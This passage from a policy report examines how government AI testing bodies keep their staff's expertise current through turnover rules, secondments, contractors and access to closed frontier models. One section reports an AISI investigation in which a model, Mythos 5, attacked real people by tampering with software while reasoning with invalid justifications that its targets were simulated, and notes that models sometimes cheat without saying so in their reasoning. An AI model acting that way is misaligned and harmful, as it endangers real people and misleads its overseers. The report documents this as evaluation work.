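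Several of AISI's leaders also changed during 2026. In May it had an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and by the end of November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Its careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist, and in October it was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung helped to set up the institute, so her new role lets it keep some of its institutional knowledge.

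### Leadership changes at CAISSI

The American centre receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each specialist cost $250,000 in salary and overheads, the whole sum would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

Congress has considered giving the centre more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered one amendment to authorise $100 million and another to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying the right numbers were not yet known, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have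 to provide the money in a separate bill.

The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its funding. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described his appointment as an interim one from the outset. The director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

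In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy there, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, CBS News' *White House national cyber director leaving his post, official says* (2026) reported that Cairncross was leaving too.

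Some people told ABC News that the move could bring the centre closer to the president, giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear political influence over its findings. The officials' own expertise could go out of date if they spend their days advising on policy instead of running tests. Their former teams would also lose experienced supervisors while the centre has no permanent director.

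A change of director can slow a tester's learning, though it does not make her existing knowledge obsolete. Someone has to approve new tests, negotiate access to models and decide which skills to hire, and an acting head who also runs a large standards agency has little time for this.

### Contract limits at the EU AI Office

At the European Commission, how long a specialist stays depends largely on the type of contract. Permanent officials usually enter through a general competition, which is slow and was not designed to find people who can test AI agents. The AI Office therefore recruited its first technology specialists in 2024 as contract agents, whom the Commission can hire more quickly.

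Under the EU's staff rules, most contract agents in the Commission's own departments can stay for at most six years. Temporary agents can also fill permanent posts for at most six years, made up of a term of up to four years and one extension of up to two. National governments can also lend experts to the office for a few years.

A contract agent who joined in 2024 would therefore have to leave by 2030 unless she won a permanent post or moved to a different kind of contract. The rules cover all the EU's institutions and are unrelated to how fast AI changes, so they apply to specialists whether or not their knowledge is up to date. Because enforcement of the AI Act began only in August 2026, the first people to gain long experience of it may reach their limit soon afterwards.

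### Fixed terms by design

DARPA deliberately limits the terms of its roughly 100 programme managers, who propose research projects, choose the universities and companies that will carry them out, and stop funding projects that fail. The managers usually come from a university, company or government laboratory and stay three to five years. Their identity badges show the date their term ends.

The agency's usual reasons for this are that a deadline creates urgency and that a new manager is more willing than an old one to end a disappointing project. The arrangement also affects how current the staff are. The earlier formula assumes that the people who leave are typical of the team. Under fixed terms, those who leave are always the people who arrived longest ago, so each replacement brings a larger gain. If terms of T years are evenly staggered and nobody learns after arriving, the average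 score is

(1 − 2^(−T/h)) / (d × T)

Five-year terms produce 20% turnover a year, the same as in the earlier example. If expertise has a two-year half-life, on average about 48% of what staff knew when hired is still current under fixed terms, compared with 37% when people leave at random.

This calculation still makes very short terms look best because it leaves out the time a newcomer needs to learn how the organisation works. A crude correction is to count everyone's first six months as zero. This is too harsh, since someone fresh from an AI company can answer technical questions in her first week, but it shows how restarting with new staff affects the result.

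| Length of term | Average score, no learning | No learning, first six months count as zero | Learning rate of 0.5, first six months count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 85% | 39% | 40% |
| 2 years | 72% | 49% | 56% |
| 4 years | 54% | 43% | 59% |
| 6 years | 42% | 34% | 59% |

If staff learn nothing after they arrive, two years is the best of these terms. If they learn at a rate of 0.5, four-year and six-year terms do equally well, and a two-year term is slightly worse. Short terms therefore make most sense for jobs with little opportunity to learn, such as a policy post in a ministry. A team that tests new models every week has less to gain from short terms, and the table does not include the value of what its members remember.

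DARPA's work also suits fixed terms better than testing does. A programme manager's project has an end date, and other people do the research. Many of the contractors and administrative staff who support the managers stay much longer and can tell a newcomer how things work. A group like AISI builds and maintains its own test software and has to compare this month's model with last year's. If everyone who designed last year's test has left, the comparison is harder to trust.

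### Short technical service in the United States

For years, the US government has run schemes that bring in technologists for short terms. One of them, the US Digital Corps, graduated its largest class so far in July 2026 (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026). The biggest scheme now is the Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into federal agencies for two years.

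Tech Force hires have been slow to start work. By May 2026 OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started. The number at work reached about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, half the goal of 1,000 for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Department of Energy's chief information officer complained that onboarding was slow. Another official said the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily placed on leave after posting about it. OPM says it is still hiring and will meet its goal.

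The scheme has versions for particular departments, including NASA Force and the Pentagon's War Force (Graham, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*, 2026). War Force aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems (Jamison, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*, 2026). The working conditions may put off some candidates. The Office of Personnel Management's *Mission Engineer*, a Tech Force job advertisement for the Department of War, rules out remote work and allows working from home only in special situations such as bad weather.

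The Tech Force resembles DARPA's system mainly in that its appointments have an end date. DARPA's managers usually arrive as established experts and control a budget, whereas Tech Force recruits are near the start of their careers and join teams that other people run. They may well know the latest programming tools better than their supervisors, but they are less likely to know how to design a convincing experiment or when to distrust a result. Those skills take longer to learn and longer to go out of date. An evaluation team could use a few such recruits but would also need more experienced staff.

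Fixed-term schemes also do little to build a permanent workforce. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal agencies had advertised only 160 full-time roles explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, compared with 318 in 2024. The count depends on the wording of advertisements, and some recent ones for jobs promoting AI did not mention AI. Brookings considers fixed-term schemes useful but argues that they work better alongside long-term staff.

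### What turnover costs

Nobody seems to have measured how much turnover harms a government AI team, so the evidence comes from related cases. The clearest evidence is about who leaves. Many of the AI experts whom the US government recruited in 2024 were still on probation when it began cutting its workforce in early 2025. Probation can last up to three years, during which agencies can dismiss people more easily. Brookings could not establish how many of the new experts left. Cutting recent recruits has the opposite effect to fixed terms, because it removes the people whose outside knowledge is most current. It also gives future candidates reason to think that a government job may not be secure.

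Voluntary departures have a similar bias if the best learners get the best offers. Deming and Noray found that graduates with higher aptitude scores left technical careers sooner, although they studied moves between occupations, not resignations from government. In the formula, losing fast learners raises turnover (q) but also lowers the learning rate (l). If turnover rose from 20% to 30% but the learning rate fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the team's average would drop from 67% to 63%, even if everyone who left were replaced by someone fully up to date.

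When people leave, they often take the reason for a rule with them. Someone who was present when AISI first allowed agents internet access in tests might remember that the decision depended on the models being weak. A newcomer who knows only the rule cannot tell when to question it. Written records help, but people rarely write down everything that seemed obvious at the time.

Security vetting can delay the work of recruits from abroad, who may be the people a testing team wants most. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But according to its careers page, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. In a role that needs vetting, which not all do, an engineer who moves from a company in San Francisco may have to wait about two years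 before she can see sensitive work, so on a two-year term she might never see it. If expertise has a half-life of two years, half of the knowledge she arrived with would have lost its value by the end of that wait, though her unclassified work might have kept her up to date.

Short stays also make it harder to finish projects. In its standing call for work on controlling AI agents, AISI asks for methods that systems more than a year away will need, so a researcher who stays for two years may leave before anyone knows whether her idea works. Federal agencies may have a similar problem with their ordinary uses of AI. Among the projects for which Brookings had details, contractors were involved in about half of those not yet in use and 72% of those in full use. Brookings suggests that agencies may recently have become better at building their own systems, or that they may be able to build a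 trial version but struggle to turn it into something lasting. Frequent departures would add to that difficulty.

Managers can reduce these losses by staggering terms so that a departing tester runs at least one full evaluation with her replacement. Managers can also keep the people who are still learning. In November 2026 a member of the House introduced a bill to give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). With that option, an agency could use a two-year term as a trial to see how quickly someone learns before deciding whether to keep her.

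## Secondments, exchanges and outside contractors

An agency that cannot hire the specialist it needs can sometimes borrow one through a secondment. The specialist's employer posts her to the agency for a limited time, with a right or expectation of return. The agency gets someone whose knowledge is current, and she can return to her employer before much of it is out of date. Agencies can also buy finished work, such as a set of test questions, from a contractor.

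### One secondment from start to finish

The main American route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets people move temporarily between federal agencies and state or local governments, universities and some non-profits. A university researcher who studies AI agents could, for example, join a federal evaluation team this way.

The agency's managers must propose the posting. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the benefit to the two organisations comes before the researcher's own wishes, though she must agree to go. She must have held a career position at the university for at least 90 days. The two employers then sign an agreement that covers her duties, the costs and how she will use her new knowledge afterwards. The posting can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more.

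The university keeps paying the researcher it lends, and the agency repays all, some or none of the cost. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, examined 53 agreements at four large agencies and found that the agencies usually repaid all or most of the cost. The Department of Energy asks the home employer to bear at least 15%. Employers did so in seven of nine cases, saving the department about $33,000 per case. NASA dropped a similar rule because most of its partner universities had no money to contribute. DARPA normally repaid salaries only up to a limit, $181,500 in 2020, and its officials called such limits one of the biggest obstacles to using the scheme.

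Before she starts, the agency checks her qualifications, background and finances, much as it would for a permanent recruit. Federal conflict-of-interest law then bars her from any matter in which she, her immediate family or her university has a financial interest, so she could not help decide whether the university gets a research grant. She can lead a project and set its deadlines, but OPM does not allow her to rate or reward federal staff.

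When a secondee's posting ends, her university must give her back her old job or a comparable one. OPM tells agencies not to offer secondees permanent posts, so the team has to learn what it can from her while she is there. Some restrictions still apply after she returns. For example, she may not lobby the government on behalf of others about a specific contract or case she worked on. Energy officials told GAO that such rules had led some candidates to decline postings.

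### From universities to government

Congress meant the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to strengthen state and local government, but since 1975 federal agencies have used it mainly to bring in university staff, according to GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989). GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) reports that 36 agencies made 3,996 agreements in fiscal years 1984 to 1988, or about 800 a year.

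The scheme is still small. Each of the four agencies in the 2022 audit took in fewer than 100 people a year between 2016 and 2020, less than 1% of its civilian workforce. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) reports that the Defense Department counted 64 participants in fiscal 2020, though the department could not count those in some of its components.

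Officials at agencies that use the scheme told GAO that it was quicker than ordinary hiring and gave them access to leading scientists, who could run a big project without giving up tenure. One secondee managed AI programmes at DARPA, which credits a resulting project with major advances in voice recognition.

GAO's findings are thin evidence that secondments keep an agency's knowledge current. GAO measured the use and costs of secondments but did not test what anyone had learned. None of the four agencies wrote formal performance evaluations for its secondees, and OPM's central database undercounted secondees. Agencies can also manage secondments poorly, as the US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG) found in its audit *HUD did not effectively negotiate, execute, or manage its agreements*.

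Academics brought in for AI testing probably know the foundations and methods better than the current facts, since they too depend on developers for access to closed models. The Act's scheme also excludes students, although doctoral students often do much of the hands-on work in a machine-learning laboratory. So a professor may arrive with excellent judgement about experiments but little recent practice running an agent.

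### From companies to government

Engineers at AI companies know most about how developers build and test the newest models, but the largest secondment schemes mostly exclude them. The American regulation, published on eCFR, requires an outside organisation to show that it is a non-profit before it can take part.

The EU's scheme for seconded national experts is also designed to keep private interests out. The European Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008) normally require the expert to come from a public employer, with case-by-case exceptions for independent non-profit universities and research organisations. Any other employer needs a special exception from the commissioner responsible for personnel. Before the posting begins, the expert and her employer must confirm in writing that they know of no conflict with her planned duties. She may not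 take instructions from her own government, do a manager's job or negotiate alone for the Commission. A department doing sensitive work must obtain security clearance for her first.

A seconded national expert's (SNE's) employer keeps paying her salary, and the Commission usually adds an allowance. At the 2026 rates in Cedefop's *Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs*, an expert whose home is 600 km away gets about €5,750 in a 30-day month. This makes secondment affordable for a junior official from a poorer country, but it does little to attract people who know how to test frontier models. They would first have to work for an eligible employer for a year, then apply through their national government.

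Not all secondments to the AI Office are for technical work. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025) advertised a 24-month post in a unit that promotes the use of AI. The requirements included a good understanding of AI technology and knowledge of public procurement and funding. The secondee would mostly coordinate policy and oversee projects, and could fall behind on testing even while working in the EU's main centre of AI expertise.

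Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) recruits from companies. Its hiring and secondment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), lists AI developers and start-ups among the backgrounds the institute wants for its technical team. For a secondee, the agency that hosts the institute pays the company a salary set on the agency's own pay scale. A company that pays its engineer more would presumably have to cover the difference.

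Most J-AISI secondees work full-time but spend one day a month back at their company, where they report on their work and ask what the company needs. Highly specialised people can come for two or three days a week instead, a pattern that Britain's NCSC also uses in its Industry 100 scheme. These arrangements help a secondee keep up with practice at her company, which a two-year absence would not. They also give the company regular information about the institute, though J-AISI lets secondees share only what they have no duty to keep confidential. J-AISI also bars the company from bidding for work that its secondee handles, but the company can still bid for the institute's other contracts.

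Similarly, the institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, a former AI researcher at IBM, is also a senior executive at the insurer Sompo, according to J-AISI (2026). J-AISI had only 35 staff in December 2025, 20 of them full-time, so it relied heavily on people with other jobs. The government planned that month to double the staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

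Britain's AISI also takes secondees, but the terms are harder to find. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, mentions only that secondees' benefits may differ from those of full-time employees. It does not specify how long they stay, who pays them or which companies' models they may test.

| Scheme | Usual home employer | Length | Who pays | A main conflict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
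| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | University, state or local government, some non-profits | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Home employer, which the agency may repay | No work on matters in which the home employer has a financial interest |
| EU seconded national experts | Public administration | 6 months to 2 years at first, up to 4 in total, exceptionally 6 | Home employer, usually with an allowance from the Commission | Written confirmation that there is no known conflict |
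| J-AISI secondments | Companies, research bodies and government | No standard length in its guide | Host agency pays the home employer on its own scale | Home company cannot bid for work its secondee handles |

### From government to companies

A government tester could learn a lot from a year inside an AI company. She would see how developers monitor a training run and which internal tests they trust, and learn about failed experiments that nobody wrote up. Few officials get this chance. The American scheme covers only non-profit partners, and even there most of the movement is into government. In the 2022 audit, each agency sent out fewer than ten people a year, except for one agency in one year. The National Science Foundation, one of the more active users, sent out 45 people between 1995 and 2000, 29 of them to universities, according to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2001).

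Managers told GAO that they could not spare a skilled employee for years, especially when her post would stay empty. The Act's scheme requires a returning official to stay in federal service for as long as she was away, or repay the costs of the posting other than her salary and benefits. Federal Times reports that conflict-of-interest laws and intellectual property agreements also restrict people when they return. An official could therefore be unable to use some of what she learned at her host organisation in her own job.

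The value of the posting depends mostly on how much she teaches her colleagues. Suppose that, in the team model used earlier, all ten testers score 67% and one returns with 100%. The team's average rises to about 70%. If she also teaches the other nine enough to close half of their gap to 100%, the average rises to about 85%. An agency that sends her straight back to her old caseload, with no time to teach, would get about a fifth of that gain.

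### What a secondee can and cannot pass on

People who move between organisations pass on methods well, particularly the parts that nobody writes down. An experienced tester can show a colleague how to recognise a broken run from the first page of its log, or why a surprisingly low score deserves a second look. A written protocol would list the steps but leave out most of these judgements. The colleague can also ask questions about her own test that a manual could not have anticipated.

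Secondees can share current facts less freely because many of the most valuable ones are trade secrets. A company secondee may know that her employer's next model is far better at hacking, but her employer's confidentiality rules still apply during the secondment, so she may have to keep this from the team designing a test for it. She could still recommend a larger token limit, because AISI has published the reasons for using one.

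Secondments therefore cannot replace a government's own access to unreleased models. The government also has to consider whether a secondee will favour the company she is returning to, which is one of the risks of the revolving door.

### Expert panels and contracted evaluators

Panels give an agency access to senior people who would not take a government job. The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Its members must be independent of AI providers, which makes their advice more credible but excludes the people who know most about unreleased models. Under a looser arrangement, J-AISI appoints individual specialists and pays them by the hour.

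An expert who meets officials occasionally can tell them a test plan is flawed, and this kind of advice stays useful for a long time. She is less likely to notice that a software update broke the test last week. To catch problems like that, an agency needs people who run evaluations regularly, whether its own staff or a contractor's.

The EU has made outside testing somewhat easier. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The evaluators still need money for staff and computing.

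Before hiring outsiders, an agency should check what its own staff can do, because otherwise it cannot tell which skills it needs from outside. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021) drew on personnel data and interviews with 31 experts in the US Defense Department. It concluded that the department employed more AI talent than its leaders realised, while it campaigned for higher salaries and exchanges with industry. Some of the armed services found their AI specialists by word of mouth. The interviews were not a representative sample, and skills that counted as AI talent in 2021 may be of limited use for testing AI agents now.

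### DualChem

In February 2025 the American centre, CAISSI, announced a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds testing systems for governments and companies. Their first benchmark, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026, and CAISSI could have struggled to build it alone. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

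Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was differed considerably from the experts'. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

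The finding about refusals is probably more useful to officials than the accuracy scores. Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, but measuring that directly takes an experiment with people, like AISI's virus study. Also, if the questions are independent, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

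The project took about 20 months from announcement to publication. Agents became much more capable during that time, and DualChem, a question-and-answer test, cannot show what an agent would do with chemistry software and several days to work. It still covers a real danger, because people ask chatbots for advice. But a government that orders a test has to predict which dangers will matter when the test is finished, even if a contractor builds it.

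### Judging work bought from outside

Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes a division of labour in which the government creates benchmarks and independent bodies do the technical testing. For DualChem, Scale helped with both the benchmark and the testing. The government chose chemistry, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that officials must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He added that Scale could easily repeat the exercise in any other field the government cared about.

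Officials can do their part only if some of them have the skills to do some of Scale's work. If 5% of the 600 answers in a benchmark like this were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Checking the sample would take a few days and require a chemist who can recognise a wrong answer. The agency would also need a tester to rerun a few of the models and read their answers, because a scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong.

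These checks matter more for a secret test. Scale sensibly keeps DualChem's questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes they would probably catch in a public benchmark. If CAISSI's staff miss those mistakes, perhaps nobody else will be able to catch them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more permanent system for outside testing. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that choose to join, and assign auditors to companies. The paper argues that safety claims now rest entirely on tests by the developers or by vendors they select. This is overstated, since AISI and CAISI also test models. The paper doubts that federal agencies can do the job alone, because recent Supreme Court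 decisions have weakened their independence.

Assigning auditors centrally would address the serious problem of companies hiring auditors they expect to be lenient. Voluntary fees are a weaker part of the plan, since a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. Accreditation could also preserve outdated methods. An auditor approved in 2025 for testing agents with a limit of 2.5 million tokens might have kept its accreditation while badly underestimating the models of 2026. The clearinghouse would need technical staff who knew when to change the standard, and they would have to stay current like other government specialists.

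A rival proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, deals with this more directly. It suggests a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, with a list of approved evaluation methods that can change as the technology does. Somebody would still have to decide when to revise the list, and people who only read auditors' reports would probably do it late.

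J-AISI lists building its own capacity for AI evaluation among its future directions, so it has apparently concluded that it cannot rely on outsiders indefinitely. An agency that keeps buying tests can at least learn from each purchase. It could assign one of its own testers to the project throughout and require the contractor to hand over the code and full records of the runs. It could also adapt a rule from the Intergovernmental Personnel Act by stating in the contract how its staff will use what they learn.

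## Hands-on access to the newest closed models

Secondees and contractors can teach an agency's staff new methods, but the staff also need a model to practise on, and only the developer can supply a closed one. A government without early access could once wait for the public release, but in April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, so waiting no longer got a government access.

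### What staff can learn at each level

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Public product | How the model treats ordinary users, including what it refuses |
| Programming interface | Success rates over many runs, with the testers' own tools and token limits |
| Reduced safeguards | How much the model can do on dangerous tasks |
| Reasoning text | Why the model acted as it did, as far as it writes its reasons down |
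| Further training | Whether the model has abilities that prompts did not bring out |
| Weights | What happens inside the model, on a copy the developer cannot change or withdraw |

An official without access to a model can still read its system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, compared that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not how capable the models were. A careful reader can notice a missing test this way, but must rely on the developer's results, which can be wrong. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. It also wrote that its judgements of capability increasingly rest on subjective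 impressions, which officials cannot check from the card alone.

The public product's safeguards can mislead a tester by hiding part of what the model can do. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, blocks high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, which is for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A tester who asked Fable 5 to break into a practice network would learn mainly about its safeguards. A programming interface would let her repeat the task hundreds of times with her own scaffold, but it wouldn't remove the safeguards.

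AISI therefore has developers switch off their models' cyber safeguards, as it did for Zero Energy, and tests configurations that are not for sale. Developers may also have a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and Anthropic used one for some of its risk analyses of Mythos Preview.

AISI's investigation of its July 2026 security incident shows what the reasoning text can add. In the incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might install. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and read the model's reasoning. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A record of its actions would have shown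 the attack without these justifications. Testers still can't treat the reasoning as a full account, because models sometimes cheat without mentioning it there.

The last two levels of access are the hardest to get. Fine-tuning a closed model requires the developer's help, and developers rarely let closed weights leave their own computers, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Staff who want to study a model's internal workings therefore usually practise on open-weight models.

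### The legal footing

No British law requires developers to let AISI test their models. AISI had nevertheless tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review*, written by its then director (Beaumont, 2025). The government had also signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Google DeepMind that included commitments to work with AISI.

The Google DeepMind agreement shows that such documents guarantee little. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. The memorandum does not define "priority" or specify how long before release AISI will get a model or which safeguards the model will have. It is not legally binding, so the government could do little if the company stopped cooperating.

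A second memorandum, on research, may do more for the staff's expertise. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes Google DeepMind sharing its private models, data and ideas with AISI and publishing jointly with it on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning. A test before release may last a few weeks, whereas joint research lets government staff see how a developer's own researchers approach a problem. In 2026 AISI added a partnership with Microsoft and red-teamed frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which customers do not see.

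CAISI's agreements in the United States are voluntary too. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

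An executive order in June then told agencies to seek agreements to test models up to 30 days before wider release. A version that President Trump shelved in May had reportedly set 90 days, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, since METR's time-horizon measurement usually takes one or two weeks, but it is probably too short to build a new test for an unexpected ability.

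The European AI Office has the strongest legal position, because the AI Act lets it request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means. But it could not enforce such requests when Mythos Preview appeared, and the Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, argued that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview there. However, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* notes that under EU guidelines even internal use can count as placing a model on the market, if it is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

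### Who could test Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Anthropic limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. About 50 companies and organisations received it through Project Glasswing, a programme to fix such weaknesses before attackers could use them. Until June, only the United States and British governments had access.

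| Public body | Access to Mythos models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Tested Mythos Preview by mid-April and Mythos 5 in July; reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before release |
| CAISSI (US) | Reportedly testing Mythos Preview in April |
| NSA (US signals intelligence) | Using Mythos Preview in April |
| CISA (US cybersecurity) | Briefed in April but without access; using Mythos by July |
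| BSI (German cybersecurity) | In talks in April, but unable to test |
| Australian government | Included in the June expansion |
| ENISA (EU cybersecurity) | Reportedly in the June expansion; began testing Mythos 5 in September |

AISI published its results within a week of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack. The staff also learned that their test ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, because the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it planned harder ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks.

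Continued access mattered as much as the first test. In April the model failed to finish a second range. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version, which finished it in three of ten attempts. An agency that had tested the model only once would have been giving ministers an outdated answer within about a month.

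Other governments knew much less. POLITICO asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Those talks gave the agency some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. The European Commission was still asking for access in May, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

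On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). Ten days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Newsday reported that Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so its exclusion cannot have lasted long.

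ENISA had to wait until September to test Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. Five months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the trend AISI estimated in February had held, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete would have slightly more than doubled in that time.

However, the delay probably set back European staff's knowledge less than these dates suggest, because Anthropic had competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, and in May OpenAI was sharing a cyber version with the AI Office. Officials who worked with it could learn many of the same methods and much about what such models could do. They would still have had several fewer weeks to warn hospitals and power companies.

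The Decoder attributes Europe's exclusion mainly to the lack of a testing body that could match AISI's technical skills. The AI Office had struggled to hire, while AISI had both the staff and good relations with developers. If this is right, access and expertise reinforce each other, and agencies that start late struggle to gain either. But skill cannot be the whole explanation, because Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that even CISA, in Anthropic's own country, lacked access to the model in April.

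### American agencies lose access

US government staff also lost access to Anthropic's models during a political dispute. In contract talks with the Defense Department, Anthropic had asked to exclude the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes what followed.

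The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, a federal site that offers AI models to agencies. The State Department and the health department also moved to drop the company, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. A judge blocked the order on 26 March. By 6 April federal workers were hearing that they could log in to Claude again, Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*.

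The interruption therefore lasted five or six weeks for many civilian staff. By the half-life formula, not much of their knowledge would become obsolete in that time. Even if current facts had a half-life of only six months, a specialist's knowledge of them would lose about 13% of its value in 38 days. The interruption would do more harm to a tester in the middle of a project, because she could not finish the runs or compare a new model with the old one. It is unclear whether CAISSI's own testers lost access.

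The Defense Department's position is still unsettled. In August the same judge struck down one of its two supply-chain designations, but in September an appeals court upheld the other, so the department can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems. Yet the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Mythos Preview in April.

Elsewhere in government, the problem was often confusion. In April agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, and it replied that it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that in June some agencies' technology chiefs still had no access, and others complained that nobody had told them how to use the model to scan their networks.

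### Frontier models as everyday tools

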